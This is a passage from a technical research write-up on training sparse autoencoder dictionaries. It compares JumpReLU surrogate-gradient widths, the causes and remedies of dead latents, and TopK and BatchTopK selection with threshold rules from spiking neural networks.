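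The last row assumes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not normalise their synthetic activations. If so, a factor of about 28 in their thousandfold increase only makes up for the missing normalisation, and the remaining factor of 36 is a real widening. They found that a width of 1.0 worked well on this data but did not show that it was necessary.

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* points out that Anthropic gave no theoretical justification for its changes. Still, Anthropic's normalisation makes a width of 2 easier to interpret. In a vector of length √n, the squares of the entries average 1, so an encoder of length 1 produces pre-activations with a typical size of 1 when averaged over all directions, whatever n is. A width of 2 is about twice that size, which is similar to the rule of Jiang and colleagues. DeepMind's width is about 6% of the corresponding typical size.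 Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so individual latents can differ a lot from this average.

All three recipes also start with a threshold greater than half the window's width, which keeps the whole window above zero. Anyone who widens the window should therefore raise the starting threshold. With DeepMind's starting threshold of 0.001 and a width of 0.033, the window would extend below zero, and the ReLU in the published pseudo-code would set every negative pre-activation to zero, which is inside the window.

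### Bias and noise in one latent

Suppose a latent's pre-activations are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 on DeepMind's scale. The table shows how many examples from a batch of 4,096 fall in each window on average.

| Threshold θ | Examples in a window of 0.001 | Examples in a window of 0.033 | Expected from the density at θ, for 0.033 | Share of the wide window below θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
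| 0.10 | 4.4 | 154 | 146 | 66% |
| 0.15 | 0.36 | 14 | 12 | 73% |
| 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 79% |

At θ = 0.1, the narrow window contains about 4 examples, give or take 2, so a density estimate from one batch is typically wrong by almost half. The wide window's count varies by only about 8%. At θ = 0.2, only about one batch in 90 has any examples in the narrow window.

The wide window has a bias instead. The Gaussian curve rises faster below the threshold than it falls above it, so the average density in the window is higher than the density at θ. The estimate is about 5% too high at θ = 0.1 and 29% too high at θ = 0.2.

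Averaging over batches reduces noise but not bias. If the threshold stayed at 0.1, the narrow window would give the better density estimate after about 75 batches. With DeepMind's learning rate, a steady gradient changes a threshold by only about half a percent over those 75 batches. At a threshold of 0.2, the narrow window would need about 1,000 batches to give the better estimate.

So in a long training run, the main drawback of the narrow window is that the threshold moves slowly. At θ = 0.2, if every example pushed the threshold in the same direction, Adam would move log θ by an average of about a tenth of the learning rate per batch with the narrow window, and by over half the learning rate with the wide one. This is consistent with complaints that L0 hardly changes early in training under DeepMind's recipe.

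An intermediate width is best for many purposes. At θ = 0.1, the density estimate has the smallest expected squared error at a width of about 0.03 for one batch and 0.0075 for an average over 1,000 batches. The best width is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of examples, so it shrinks slowly. A run could therefore start with a wide window to get the thresholds moving, then narrow it to reduce the bias.

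A wide window also makes the average of I, the estimated increase in squared error when the latent switches off, too high. I is too large for inactive examples, and the wide window contains more of these than active ones (66% are inactive at θ = 0.1). For a one-latent dictionary like the earlier one, the average I is about 20% too high, which would make the threshold settle too low and L0 too high.

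Replacing I with D, the exact change in squared error for each example, would leave the average only about 6% too low. This replacement, proposed earlier to reduce noise, would therefore also reduce bias, especially with wide windows. These figures are derived for a Gaussian latent and would need to be confirmed by an experiment on real dictionaries.

### How the threshold rescales its own gradient

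DeepMind trains log θ, and the full gradient for it is

(1/N) · Σ (θ/ε) · (2θ d·(x − x̂) − λ) · K((z − θ)/ε)

If θ doubles while the remaining error and the number of examples in the window stay the same, the reconstruction part of the gradient grows fourfold and the penalty part doubles. The reconstruction part grows faster because a latent with a higher threshold contributes more when it is only just active, so switching it off increases the reconstruction error more.

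The common factor θ/ε only scales the gradient. Adam's rescaling removes most of this effect, so thresholds are fairly insensitive to the surrogate's height. Encoder weights would be more sensitive if they also received the surrogate gradient, because it would be only one part of their total gradient. Doubling the surrogate's height would double its contribution relative to the ordinary gradient.

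Now suppose the width grows with the threshold, so that ε = κθ for some constant κ. The gradient for log θ becomes

(1/Nκ) · Σ (I − λ) · K((z/θ − 1)/κ)

With a window proportional to the threshold, ε = κθ, the factor θ/ε becomes the constant 1/κ. Kook and colleagues had to multiply spikes by the threshold to achieve this. A JumpReLU latent already jumps by θ at its threshold, which has the same effect on the reconstruction part, and training log θ does the same for the penalty part. DeepMind's method could therefore use such a window with a small change to the code.

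This wouldn't work as well if the surrogate gradient were passed to the encoder. The L0 penalty's surrogate derivative with respect to the pre-activation would be K/(κθ), which becomes very large for small thresholds, and training log θ doesn't rescale the encoder's gradient.

A window proportional to the threshold might be useful because thresholds can rise a long way during training. DeepMind's window has a fixed width equal to the initial threshold. If the threshold rises to 0.1, the window is only 1% as wide as the threshold. Kook and colleagues describe this problem with fixed-width windows when thresholds are large.

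### A separate width for each latent

Two latents can have the same threshold but pre-activations with very different spreads. The approach of Jiang and colleagues suggests a way to adjust each latent's width during training, which Rajamanoharan said was still needed:

εᵢ = c · sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of latent i's pre-activations, and c is the same for every latent. The estimate takes little compute and uses every example in the batch, so it remains stable even when the window is empty. The backward pass would treat εᵢ as a constant. None of the three recipes above sets its width this way, so the proposal is an analogy with spiking networks and still needs a test.

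The factor of 2 from Jiang and colleagues would be too large. Their thresholds start about one standard deviation above the mean potential. If a latent with Gaussian pre-activations is active on 0.1% of inputs, its threshold is about three standard deviations above the mean, where the density changes much faster. For the latent in the table, c = 2 would give a width of 0.1, which would overestimate the density at θ = 0.2 about fivefold.

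A more sensible starting point would be c = 0.2, which gives the same latent a width of 0.01. At θ = 0.2, about one batch in nine would have an example in the window, and the density estimate would be only 2 to 3% too high. Limiting the width to twice the threshold would also keep the window above zero. Some latents would still have no examples in their windows, a problem discussed in the next section.

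Real pre-activations are not Gaussian. A good latent should have a large cluster of values near zero, from inputs without its feature, and a smaller cluster of higher values, from inputs with it. The threshold belongs in the gap between them. If the feature is rare, the standard deviation mostly reflects the spread of the large cluster, so a window whose width is a small multiple of it should usually not reach that cluster. If the feature is common, the distance between the clusters inflates the standard deviation, and the window may become too wide.

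Without any training, an experimenter could use a very narrow window and about 100 million tokens to estimate the true slope of an existing dictionary's expected loss with respect to each latent's threshold. They could then compare this slope with single-batch estimates from four kinds of window: fixed narrow, fixed wide, proportional to the threshold, and proportional to the latent's spread. Training runs with the same four rules should start with thresholds high enough to keep every window above zero, and should send the surrogate gradient only to the thresholds. The resulting dictionaries should be compared at equal L0.

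The synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench* may be too uniform to show whether separate widths help. The average strength of its features when present ranges only from 4 to 5, so a single width may suit most latents. Dictionaries trained on a language model would probably be a clearer test.

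## Units that never fire

Some latents have no pre-activations near their threshold, so even a fairly wide window gives them no gradient. Researchers call a latent dead if it never or almost never activates. A dead latent uses memory but contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and in some dictionaries most latents end up dead.

Spiking networks can have silent neurons, a problem similar to dead latents in sparse dictionaries. Researchers have found ways to get these neurons firing, but how much those methods help with dictionaries depends on why the latents die.

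### What a silent neuron can still learn

Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives an input X of 1 through a weight W of 0.5, and passes its spike S to an output y through a second weight V. Its potential is 0.5, so it stays silent. Backpropagation gives

dL/dW = (dL/dy) · V · (surrogate derivative) · X

dL/dV = (dL/dy) · S

With the 2017 SuperSpike formula and k = 10, the surrogate derivative is about 0.03, so W gets a small gradient, but V gets none because S is 0. V is therefore trained only once W has grown enough to make the neuron fire.

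This is enough in a shallow network. In *Fluctuation-driven initialization for spiking neural network training*, Rossbroich, Gygax and Zenke (2022) trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on synthetic spike patterns and spoken digits. The networks came close to the best accuracy even when their initial weights were so small that no hidden neuron fired.

Silent units are a bigger problem in deeper networks. A layer that receives no spikes gets no weight updates, and each silent layer shrinks the gradient passing back through it about a hundredfold. In one network with seven hidden layers, moderately small starting weights left the last three layers silent. A taller surrogate prevented the shrinkage while the layers were silent, but the gradients exploded once neurons began to fire.

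### Starting with neurons that fire

Rossbroich and colleagues instead choose the starting weights so that each neuron's potential fluctuates enough to cross the threshold now and then. For n inputs that each spike at a rate ν, they draw the weights from a distribution with mean zero and variance

σ_W² = σ_U² / (n · ν · ε̂)

Here σ_U is the desired standard deviation of the potential, and ε̂ is the integral of the potential's squared response to one input spike, which measures how strong and long-lasting that response is. They recommend setting the threshold one to three standard deviations above the average potential.

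They compared this rule with Kaiming initialisation, which is a standard choice for conventional networks and ignores how often the inputs spike. They also tried Kaiming initialisation with a penalty that raises a neuron's incoming weights whenever its firing rate falls below a floor. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task and number of hidden layers | Kaiming | Kaiming with firing-rate floor | Firing-based initialisation |
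|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 3 | 83.1 | – | 82.7 |
| Spoken digits, 7 | 4.5 | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 images, 2 | 59.5 | – | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10 images, 4 | 10.0 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Gesture videos, 6 | 54.6 | – | 86.7 |
| Gesture videos, 8 | 9.1 | 82.3 | 86.4 |

The deepest networks with Kaiming initialisation stayed at chance on all three tasks, but either a special initialisation or a firing-rate floor made networks of that depth trainable. The floor did better on CIFAR-10, so the exact rule seems to matter less than getting the neurons to fire.

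The floor also worked when applied only temporarily. In networks with three hidden layers, ten epochs of training on the floor alone, before training on the task, were usually enough. In rare cases, the neurons stopped firing again after the floor was removed.

A dictionary has only one thresholded layer, so the shallow networks are the better comparison. They recovered from complete silence because a surrogate gradient reached their incoming weights, but threshold-only training provides no such gradient.

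### How a rising threshold can kill a latent

Under DeepMind's recipe, each example in the window contributes I − λ to the threshold's gradient, where I is the estimated increase in squared error from switching the latent off. If I averages less than λ across the window, the gradient is negative and the threshold rises. Fewer inputs then activate the latent, and fewer fall in the window.

The table follows the Gaussian latent from the previous section, whose pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.05, with batches of 4,096.

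| Threshold θ | Inputs that activate the latent | Batches per threshold signal, window 0.001 | Batches per threshold signal, window 0.033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 in 740 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 32,000 | 91 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 3.5 million | 8,200 | 170 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1 billion | 2 million | 35,000 |

At θ = 0.3, only about one example in a run of 8 billion tokens would fall within the narrow window, so the threshold effectively stops moving. The latent's encoder and decoder weights have also stopped changing, because only inputs that activate the latent update them. If later changes in the rest of the dictionary made this latent useful again, almost nothing would bring its threshold back down. With the wider window, the threshold still gets stuck, but later.

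The calculation above is for a latent that hasn't found a feature. A latent that matches a real feature is less likely to stop firing, because its pre-activations include a second cluster of high values that keep activating it as the threshold rises.

This kind of death seems uncommon with DeepMind's recipe, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed no special measures against dead latents. One likely reason is that thresholds start at 0.001 and rise slowly. If pre-activations centre on zero, about half of all inputs activate each latent at first, so it has a long time to find a useful direction.

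### What a wide surrogate would add

If the surrogate gradient were sent to every parameter, an inactive latent's encoder could learn from any input that puts the latent's pre-activation inside the window. Activation vectors are dense, so one such input would update nearly all of that encoder's weights.

| Parameter of an inactive latent | Surrogate to thresholds only | Surrogate to every parameter |
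|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights and bias | No gradient | Gradient if the pre-activation is in the window |
| Threshold | Gradient if the pre-activation is in the window | The same |
| Decoder direction | No gradient | No gradient |

The gradient for the decoder direction, like the one for the weight V in the spiking example, includes the latent's output as a factor. The direction therefore can't be trained until the latent activates, however wide the surrogate is.

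The decoder direction d determines which way the encoder's gradient points. An inactive latent in the window adds (λ − I)·x/ε to that gradient, where I = 2θ d·(x − x̂). With θ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, gradient descent raises the pre-activation only if the remaining error along d is larger than 0.0625. If the error is smaller or points the other way, gradient descent lowers the pre-activation, which moves the latent further from activating.

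A decoder direction d that matches no feature points against the remaining error about as often as along it. The average of I is then roughly zero, so the penalty λ determines the outcome, and a wide surrogate could make such a latent harder to revive. Inputs whose errors line up with d would still turn the encoder towards them, but a random direction lines up only weakly with any particular error.

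Templeton, Batson and Henighan (2024) of Anthropic described a similar process in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, a note on dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. In very wide dictionaries, most latents fired extremely rarely and had decoder directions that looked random. They suggest that these latents never learned a useful direction, so the gradient pushed them down whenever they activated. A silent neuron in a small spiking classifier is in a better position, because the network can't solve its task until some hidden neurons fire.

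### Reviving latents by rebuilding the error

Resampling revives dead latents by periodically replacing their weights during training. It points each dead latent's encoder and decoder toward an input that the dictionary reconstructs badly. No gradient has to reach the latent, and it restarts with a direction in which there is reconstruction error to reduce.

The auxiliary loss used with TopK dictionaries does this gradually. It takes the dictionary's remaining error e = x − x̂ and trains the dead latents to reconstruct it:

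L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

where ê is the sum of the dead latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its pre-activation. The dead latents don't have to win a place among the k largest pre-activations to contribute, so their encoder and decoder weights both get ordinary gradients. If the code first sets negative pre-activations to zero, however, a latent still needs a positive one to learn.

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) give this loss a weight of 1/32 and use up to 2,048 dead latents at a time. A JumpReLU version would have to bypass the thresholds in the same way. The encoder weights could then grow until the pre-activations cross the thresholds, even though the thresholds get no gradient from this loss.

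An older Anthropic method called ghost grads combined the auxiliary loss with something close to a surrogate gradient of unlimited width. It passed the dead latents through an exponential function, whose slope is never zero, and trained them to reconstruct part of the remaining error. According to a February 2024 note by Conerly, the method helped a lot with one-layer language models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. The team later revised its views on the method.

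A bug in the code also marked every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing it increased the training loss, so early gradients for all latents may have helped.

### Anthropic's pre-activation loss

The January 2025 recipe from Conerly and colleagues adds a different penalty, which they call the pre-act loss and found very helpful against dead latents:

L_P = λ_P · Σ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ) · ‖dᵢ‖

An active latent's output fᵢ is above its threshold, so its term in the loss is zero. An inactive latent has fᵢ = 0, so its term is θᵢ·‖dᵢ‖. Gradient descent can reduce this term by lowering the threshold or shortening the decoder direction. The encoder weights don't appear in the term, and the printed derivative of JumpReLU with respect to its input is zero for an inactive latent, so the loss as printed gives the encoder no gradient.

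That would limit what the loss can do. The threshold always stays positive, so a latent whose pre-activations are all negative would stay dead. A latent with some positive pre-activations could still be slow to recover. At the default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, Adam would take at least 3,500 steps, or about 114 million examples, to halve a threshold.

If the code also sends the surrogate gradient to the encoder, as described in the text, latents with pre-activations in the window would receive a gradient from the loss. With a threshold of 1.1 and a width of 2, the window runs from 0.1 to 2.1, so a latent whose pre-activations all lie below 0.1 would still receive no gradient from the loss.

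Judging by the name, the code may instead use the pre-activation zᵢ where the formula has the output fᵢ. Every input that fails to activate a latent would then raise the latent's encoder bias and turn its weights towards that input, however far the pre-activation is from the threshold. A completely dead latent's weights would turn towards the average activation vector. This would closely resemble the firing-rate floor of Rossbroich and colleagues, which raises a silent neuron's incoming weights regardless of what the neuron should respond to. The two versions could revive very different numbers of latents, so it is worth testing both when reproducing the recipe.

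Applying a loss before the activation function isn't enough to revive latents. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu et al., 2026) matches phrases to image regions using pre-activations, taken before the TopK step, so its loss also reaches latents that weren't selected. But it squares the pre-activations first, so strengthening a latent's response can make a negative pre-activation more negative.

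### Choosing the biases so that latents start active

Conerly and colleagues also set each latent's starting bias so that the latent activates on a fraction 10,000/m of the inputs, where m is the number of latents. They believe this is important for avoiding dead latents. With 131,072 latents the fraction is 7.6%, so a batch of 32,768 examples activates each latent about 2,500 times.

If pre-activations are Gaussian, an activation rate of 7.6% puts the threshold 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Under the same assumption, Anthropic's rule puts the threshold within the one to three standard deviations that Rossbroich and colleagues recommend for spiking networks when the dictionary has between about 63,000 and 7.4 million latents.

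Naihin and Stambler's encoder scores each latent mainly by the angle between its weights and the input, multiplied by a learned scale. On Mistral-7B, they first used a starting scale about ten times too large for the activations at layer 8, and every latent died. They fixed this by basing the starting scale on the measured length of the activation vectors, much as the spiking rule sets its starting point from the data.

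### How many latents die

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that about 40% of the latents in their original Gated dictionaries were dead at one layer. Naihin and Stambler found even more in ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents, trained on 50 million tokens from Qwen3-8B without the auxiliary loss.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained TopK dictionaries with 9,216 latents on Gemini embeddings, which represent a whole medical text or query as one vector.

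| Study | Setting | Dead without the auxiliary loss | Dead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naihin and Stambler | Layer 9 | 61.0% | – |
| Naihin and Stambler | Layer 18 | 82.8% | About 0% |
| Naihin and Stambler | Layer 27 | 78.3% | – |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 64 active latents per text | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 128 active latents per text | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) |

The rate of about 0% comes from a dictionary with four times as many latents and ten times as much training data, so the Qwen rows don't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss. The Gemini comparison isolates it better, although the count of 38 is an average over three runs that varied a lot.

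The studies also define dead latents differently. In Naihin and Stambler's training code, a latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, and their percentages presumably use the same cutoff. Bouchacourt and Brison count a latent as dead if it activates on none of their roughly 246,000 training texts and queries. *SynthSAEBench* uses the same kind of definition with its evaluation set.

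These cutoffs can classify the same latent differently. The Gaussian latent with θ = 0.25 activates on one input in 3.5 million, so it would have a 93% chance of counting as dead over 246,000 inputs, 56% over 2 million and only 6% over 10 million. Some latents that count as dead on a small evaluation set therefore do activate, but rarely.

### Out of reach or not needed

A wide surrogate gradient should help if latents die only because no gradient reaches them. It should do little if the dictionary has more latents than it can use, or if the dead latents are stuck with useless directions.

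DeepMind's recipe is evidence that lack of reach is not the main cause of dead latents. The recipe seems to produce few of them, even though its surrogate is the narrowest of all and never reaches the encoder. BatchTopK also sends no gradient to unselected latents, but without the auxiliary loss most of its latents died on Qwen3-8B. One difference is that DeepMind's thresholds start near zero, which leaves more latents active early in training, while Naihin and Stambler's BatchTopK dictionaries allow an average of only 80 active latents per token from the first step.

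Their experiments with dictionary size at layer 27 also suggest that the share of dead latents depends on how many are active per token. Tripling the number of latents from about 16,000 to 49,000, with 80 still active per token, raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live latents grew only from about 3,700 to 5,200. When they also tripled the number active per token to 240, the dead share fell to 31.2%, leaving about 34,000 alive. Most of the additional latents could learn something when more were allowed to activate for each token.

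Surplus capacity doesn't explain all the dead latents either. On Gemma 2 2B without the auxiliary loss, ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries had 54 to 69% dead latents, while the angle-based version had at most 0.1% and reconstructed the activations better. Both had the same number of latents, so at least some of the dead ones could have been useful. But the angle-based version kept its latents alive by scoring them differently in the forward pass, without a surrogate gradient.

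Similarly, in *SynthSAEBench*, the data contain 16,384 true features and the dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, so there is always another feature to learn. Dead latents still seem to explain why Matryoshka dictionaries, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, do worse at low L0. A low limit on the number of active latents can leave some latents unused even when many features remain to be learned.

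Keeping latents alive doesn't guarantee that they are useful. When Bouchacourt and Brison added the auxiliary loss, their dictionaries became no better at retrieving relevant documents. Performance stayed about the same on the training domain and fell in three of ten tests on other medical collections. Nearly all latents were alive in the larger Qwen dictionary that Naihin and Stambler trained with the auxiliary loss, but 55,789 had no counterpart in the angle-based dictionary. These fired mostly on tokens with unusually long activation vectors and did not improve accuracy in sparse probing with five latents.

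Some latents may also learn slowly. A feature present on one input in 10,000 contributes to only that share of the average gradient, so plain gradient descent learns its direction very slowly. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) derive a correction that gives rare and common features the same local learning rate.

The BeFOND model matched Gemma Scope dictionaries in sparse probing after about 6 million training tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. BeFOND also has no encoder and finds the active latents for each input by repeated refinement, so this comparison doesn't show how much the correction contributes. A wide surrogate would not make the same correction, and Adam's rescaling already makes part of it.

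Spiking research seems more useful for preventing dead latents than for reviving them. The evidence best supports starting with latents that fire often, which Anthropic's initial biases and DeepMind's low initial thresholds both ensure. For latents that are already dead, the auxiliary loss has a clear advantage over a surrogate gradient because it trains the decoder direction as well as the encoder.

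The temporary firing-rate floor suggests a way to test why particular latents died. An experimenter could take a dictionary with many dead latents, switch on the auxiliary loss until most of them activate, then switch it off and continue training. If the latents stay active and the dictionary recovers more true features at the same L0, they had died only because they received no gradient. If they die again, the dictionary probably had no room for them. A second run could test whether a wide surrogate on the encoder, used in place of the auxiliary loss, revives the same latents. The *SynthSAEBench* data would suit both runs because it has known features for the revived latents to learn.

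## Learned thresholds, self-adjusting thresholds and fixed-count selection

A latent whose threshold has risen too far stays silent, because gradient descent can move the threshold only while some inputs fall near it. Some spiking networks adjust their thresholds by rules that need no gradient, so they keep adjusting them even when a neuron is silent. TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries avoid the problem by keeping a fixed number of latents active instead of learning thresholds.

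### Three rules for a spiking threshold

A neuron's threshold can rise each time the neuron fires and then decay back. Bellec and colleagues used such neurons in the recurrent spiking networks they trained in 2018. In discrete time steps the rule is

θ[t] = θ₀ + a[t]

a[t+1] = ρa[t] + κS[t]

where κ is the rise after a spike (S = 1) and ρ is the fraction of the rise that remains after each further step. With a fixed threshold of 1 and a constant input of 1, the neuron from the first section fires at steps 3, 5, 8 and 10. With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, it fires only at steps 3, 6 and 10. The threshold keeps a trace of recent firing, which the network can use as memory. According to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Training High-Performance Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bellec's networks reached 96.4% accuracy on sequential MNIST, in which the network sees a handwritten digit one pixel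 at a time.

DIET-SNN instead treats the threshold as an ordinary parameter and trains it together with the weights and the leak:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η is the learning rate. The derivative passes through the spike, so this rule needs a surrogate gradient. DIET-SNN reached 69.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and Zhou and colleagues report that training the thresholds and leaks made its spikes sparser. They list no result for the same network with fixed thresholds, so the accuracy doesn't show how much the learned thresholds contributed.

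Homeostatic rules move the threshold until the neuron fires at a chosen rate p:

θ ← θ + γ(y − p)

Here γ is a small step size and y is the neuron's activity on the latest input, in the simplest case 1 if it spikes and 0 if it doesn't. A spike then raises the threshold by γ(1 − p) and the absence of one lowers it by γp, so the threshold stops drifting only when the neuron fires on a fraction p of inputs. Peter Földiák used this rule in 1990 in a small network that learned to represent images of horizontal and vertical lines with one unit per line. In 2011 Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese used it in SAILnet, a spiking network that learned a sparse dictionary from patches of natural images. The learned elements resembled the varied shapes that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

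| Spiking rule | What moves the threshold | Closest dictionary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rise and decay | The neuron's own recent spikes | None |
| Gradient descent | The slope of the loss | JumpReLU, with one threshold per latent |
| Target rate | The gap between the neuron's firing rate and p | Controls on L0 or on very frequent latents |

The rise-and-decay rule has no counterpart in standard dictionaries because they have no time steps. Even *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which learns a separate timescale for each feature, uses BatchTopK to choose the active latents at each token.

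### Why a single target rate would distort a dictionary

Training moves a JumpReLU threshold to the point where a borderline activation reduces the squared error by the sparsity penalty λ on average, regardless of how often the latent fires. A homeostatic threshold instead adjusts until the latent fires at the target rate p, regardless of how much its activations reduce the error.

The homeostatic rule needs no examples near the threshold, so it could make the stranded latents from the previous section active again, though it would not give them useful directions.

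The main problem is that features differ greatly in how often they occur. Földiák's lines all appeared equally often, so one target rate suited every unit. In *SynthSAEBench*, the most common feature occurs in 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%, a spread that imitates the power laws in natural data. Inputs contain an average of 34 of the 16,384 features, so a dictionary with one latent per feature and the same total activity would have a target rate of 0.21%.

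If each latent kept its direction, the latent for the most common feature could respond to at most 0.5% of that feature's occurrences, and at least 76% of the activations of the latent for the rarest feature would be false. If the weights adapted too, the dictionary could meet the target by splitting the most common feature among about 190 latents and merging about four of the rarest features into one latent.

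Allowing a range of firing frequencies would do less harm than setting a single target. The threshold would fall if a latent fired less often than some very low floor, rise if it fired more often than a ceiling, and follow the loss gradient in between. The floor is based on an analogy with spiking networks and still needs to be tested.

Gemma Scope 2 already sets a soft ceiling on how often latents fire, through an extra penalty on very frequent ones. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable, which supports discouraging them. But if language models have any genuine features as common as the most common ones in *SynthSAEBench*, a strict ceiling of 10% would distort those too.

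### Controlling the total number of active latents

The main sparsity penalty in Gemma Scope 2 controls the total instead. For a target L*, it is

λ · (2/L*) · (L0 − L*)²

The slope of this expression, 4λ(L0 − L*)/L*, is the marginal penalty for one more active latent. With a target of 100, the slope is 4λ when 200 latents are active, λ when 125 are active and zero when 100 are. Below the target it is negative, so activating more latents lowers the penalty.

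McDougall and colleagues chose the factor 2/L* so that the quadratic penalty's gradient would roughly match that of the ordinary L0 penalty when L0 is twice the target. With the printed formula, the two penalties are equal at that point, but the quadratic penalty's gradient is four times as large.

Exactly at the target, the quadratic penalty has zero slope, so nothing offsets the benefit of activating another latent. L0 should therefore settle a little above the target. If the ordinary penalty would need a coefficient λ₀ to reach the target, L0 overshoots it under the quadratic penalty by a fraction of about λ₀/4λ, or 5% when λ = 5λ₀.

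The printed formula also applies the penalty to each input separately. The average penalty therefore includes the variance of L0 between inputs, which discourages the dictionary from using more latents on complicated inputs than on simple ones. Averaging L0 over the batch before applying the penalty would avoid this.

*SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that adjusts the sparsity coefficient during training. After each batch, it multiplies the coefficient by 1 + Δ if a running average of L0 is above the target and by 1 − Δ if it is below, where

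Δ = 0.0003 · g · tanh(10 · |L0 − L*| / L*)

The gain g is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 while L0 is moving towards the target, which prevents large overshoots. With a target of 25 and a running average that stays at 30, the coefficient would double in about 2,400 of the roughly 195,000 batches in a full run. The adjustments accumulate for as long as the error remains, so this controller doesn't have the steady overshoot of the quadratic penalty.

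Both methods apply homeostasis to the dictionary as a whole. They adjust a sparsity penalty shared by all latents, and each latent's threshold then settles where its borderline activations improve reconstruction just enough to offset that penalty. Common and rare features can therefore keep their natural frequencies.

### The case for a fixed count

TopK sets L0 exactly by keeping the k largest pre-activations on each input and setting the rest to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) train TopK autoencoders on the reconstruction error, with an auxiliary loss for dead latents. Each input in effect has its own threshold, between its kth and (k+1)th largest pre-activations. Sorting determines this threshold, so there is no threshold parameter to train and no sparsity penalty to differentiate.

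TopK still contains a step. A small change in the encoder weights can swap one selected latent for another, which makes the reconstruction error jump. The ordinary gradient omits the effect of these swaps, just as DeepMind's encoder gradient omits the effect of latents crossing their thresholds. But a swap leaves L0 unchanged, so the term missing from the gradient involves only the reconstruction error.

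TopK has strong practical advantages. It needs no surrogate width, starting threshold or sparsity coefficient. Its cutoff also adjusts immediately when the pre-activations grow or shrink, whereas a learned threshold may need hundreds of millions of tokens to move as far.

Exact control of L0 also makes experiments easier to compare. Gao and colleagues could fit a formula for error as a function of k and the number of latents, while for other designs they had to interpolate between runs with different L0. They scaled TopK to 16 million latents, training on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the latents were dead.

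They also found signs that TopK removes false activations. On GPT-2 small, they described each latent by the short token patterns that activate it. At a similar L0, these descriptions covered over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. A JumpReLU threshold also removes weak activations, so this result is stronger evidence against plain ReLU than against learned thresholds.

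TopK's main weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removed this restriction by applying the limit to a whole batch. For n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the nk largest pre-activations, regardless of which inputs they come from. The table shows a batch of three inputs with k = 2.

| Input | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
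|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 5.0, 3.0 | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 |
| B | 2.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.5, 0.4 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.2 |

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalty for using a latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. DeepMind's L0 penalty instead fixes the multiplier and lets L0 vary.

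During training, the latents that are active on one input depend on the rest of the batch. If input B were blank, for example, the rule would keep the value of 1.0 on input C. Researchers who want to inspect a single text can't use such a rule, so Bussmann and colleagues replace it after training. They record the smallest value kept in each of many batches, 1.2 in the example batch, and average these values. The dictionary then uses the JumpReLU function with this average as the threshold for all latents.

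Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, training each dictionary on a billion tokens. At the same average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and disturbed the language model's predictions less. One dictionary used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Most of the inputs with the fewest active latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

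On GPT-2, BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU and disturbed predictions less. On Gemma, it reconstructed better at every L0 but disturbed predictions less only at the lowest L0, 16. The JumpReLU dictionaries may have been at a disadvantage because they used DeepMind's narrow bandwidth with only half the training tokens that SAELens recommends for that bandwidth. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the JumpReLU dictionaries used a much wider bandwidth, the two methods performed almost equally well.

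Another problem affects both fixed-count selection and learned thresholds. In many language models, a few enormous activations put most of the variance along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries from different random seeds and looked at the 50 latents whose removal harmed the model's predictions most. With TopK on GPT-2, only 5.5% of these latents had a close match in another run.

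TopK doesn't penalise the size of activations, so many different sets of latents can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK, the share of matching latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached only 17.5% and 11.5%, which suggests that the cause is the missing size penalty rather than the fixed count. However, the JumpReLU thresholds in this experiment followed a schedule and weren't learned.

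### What a single threshold costs

In the simplest case, a single threshold for the whole dictionary works as well as a separate one for each latent. The best threshold in the one-latent dictionary with λ = 0.1 was √λ, or about 0.32. The same threshold would be best throughout a larger dictionary if the latents' directions were perpendicular and of length 1 and there were no false activations.

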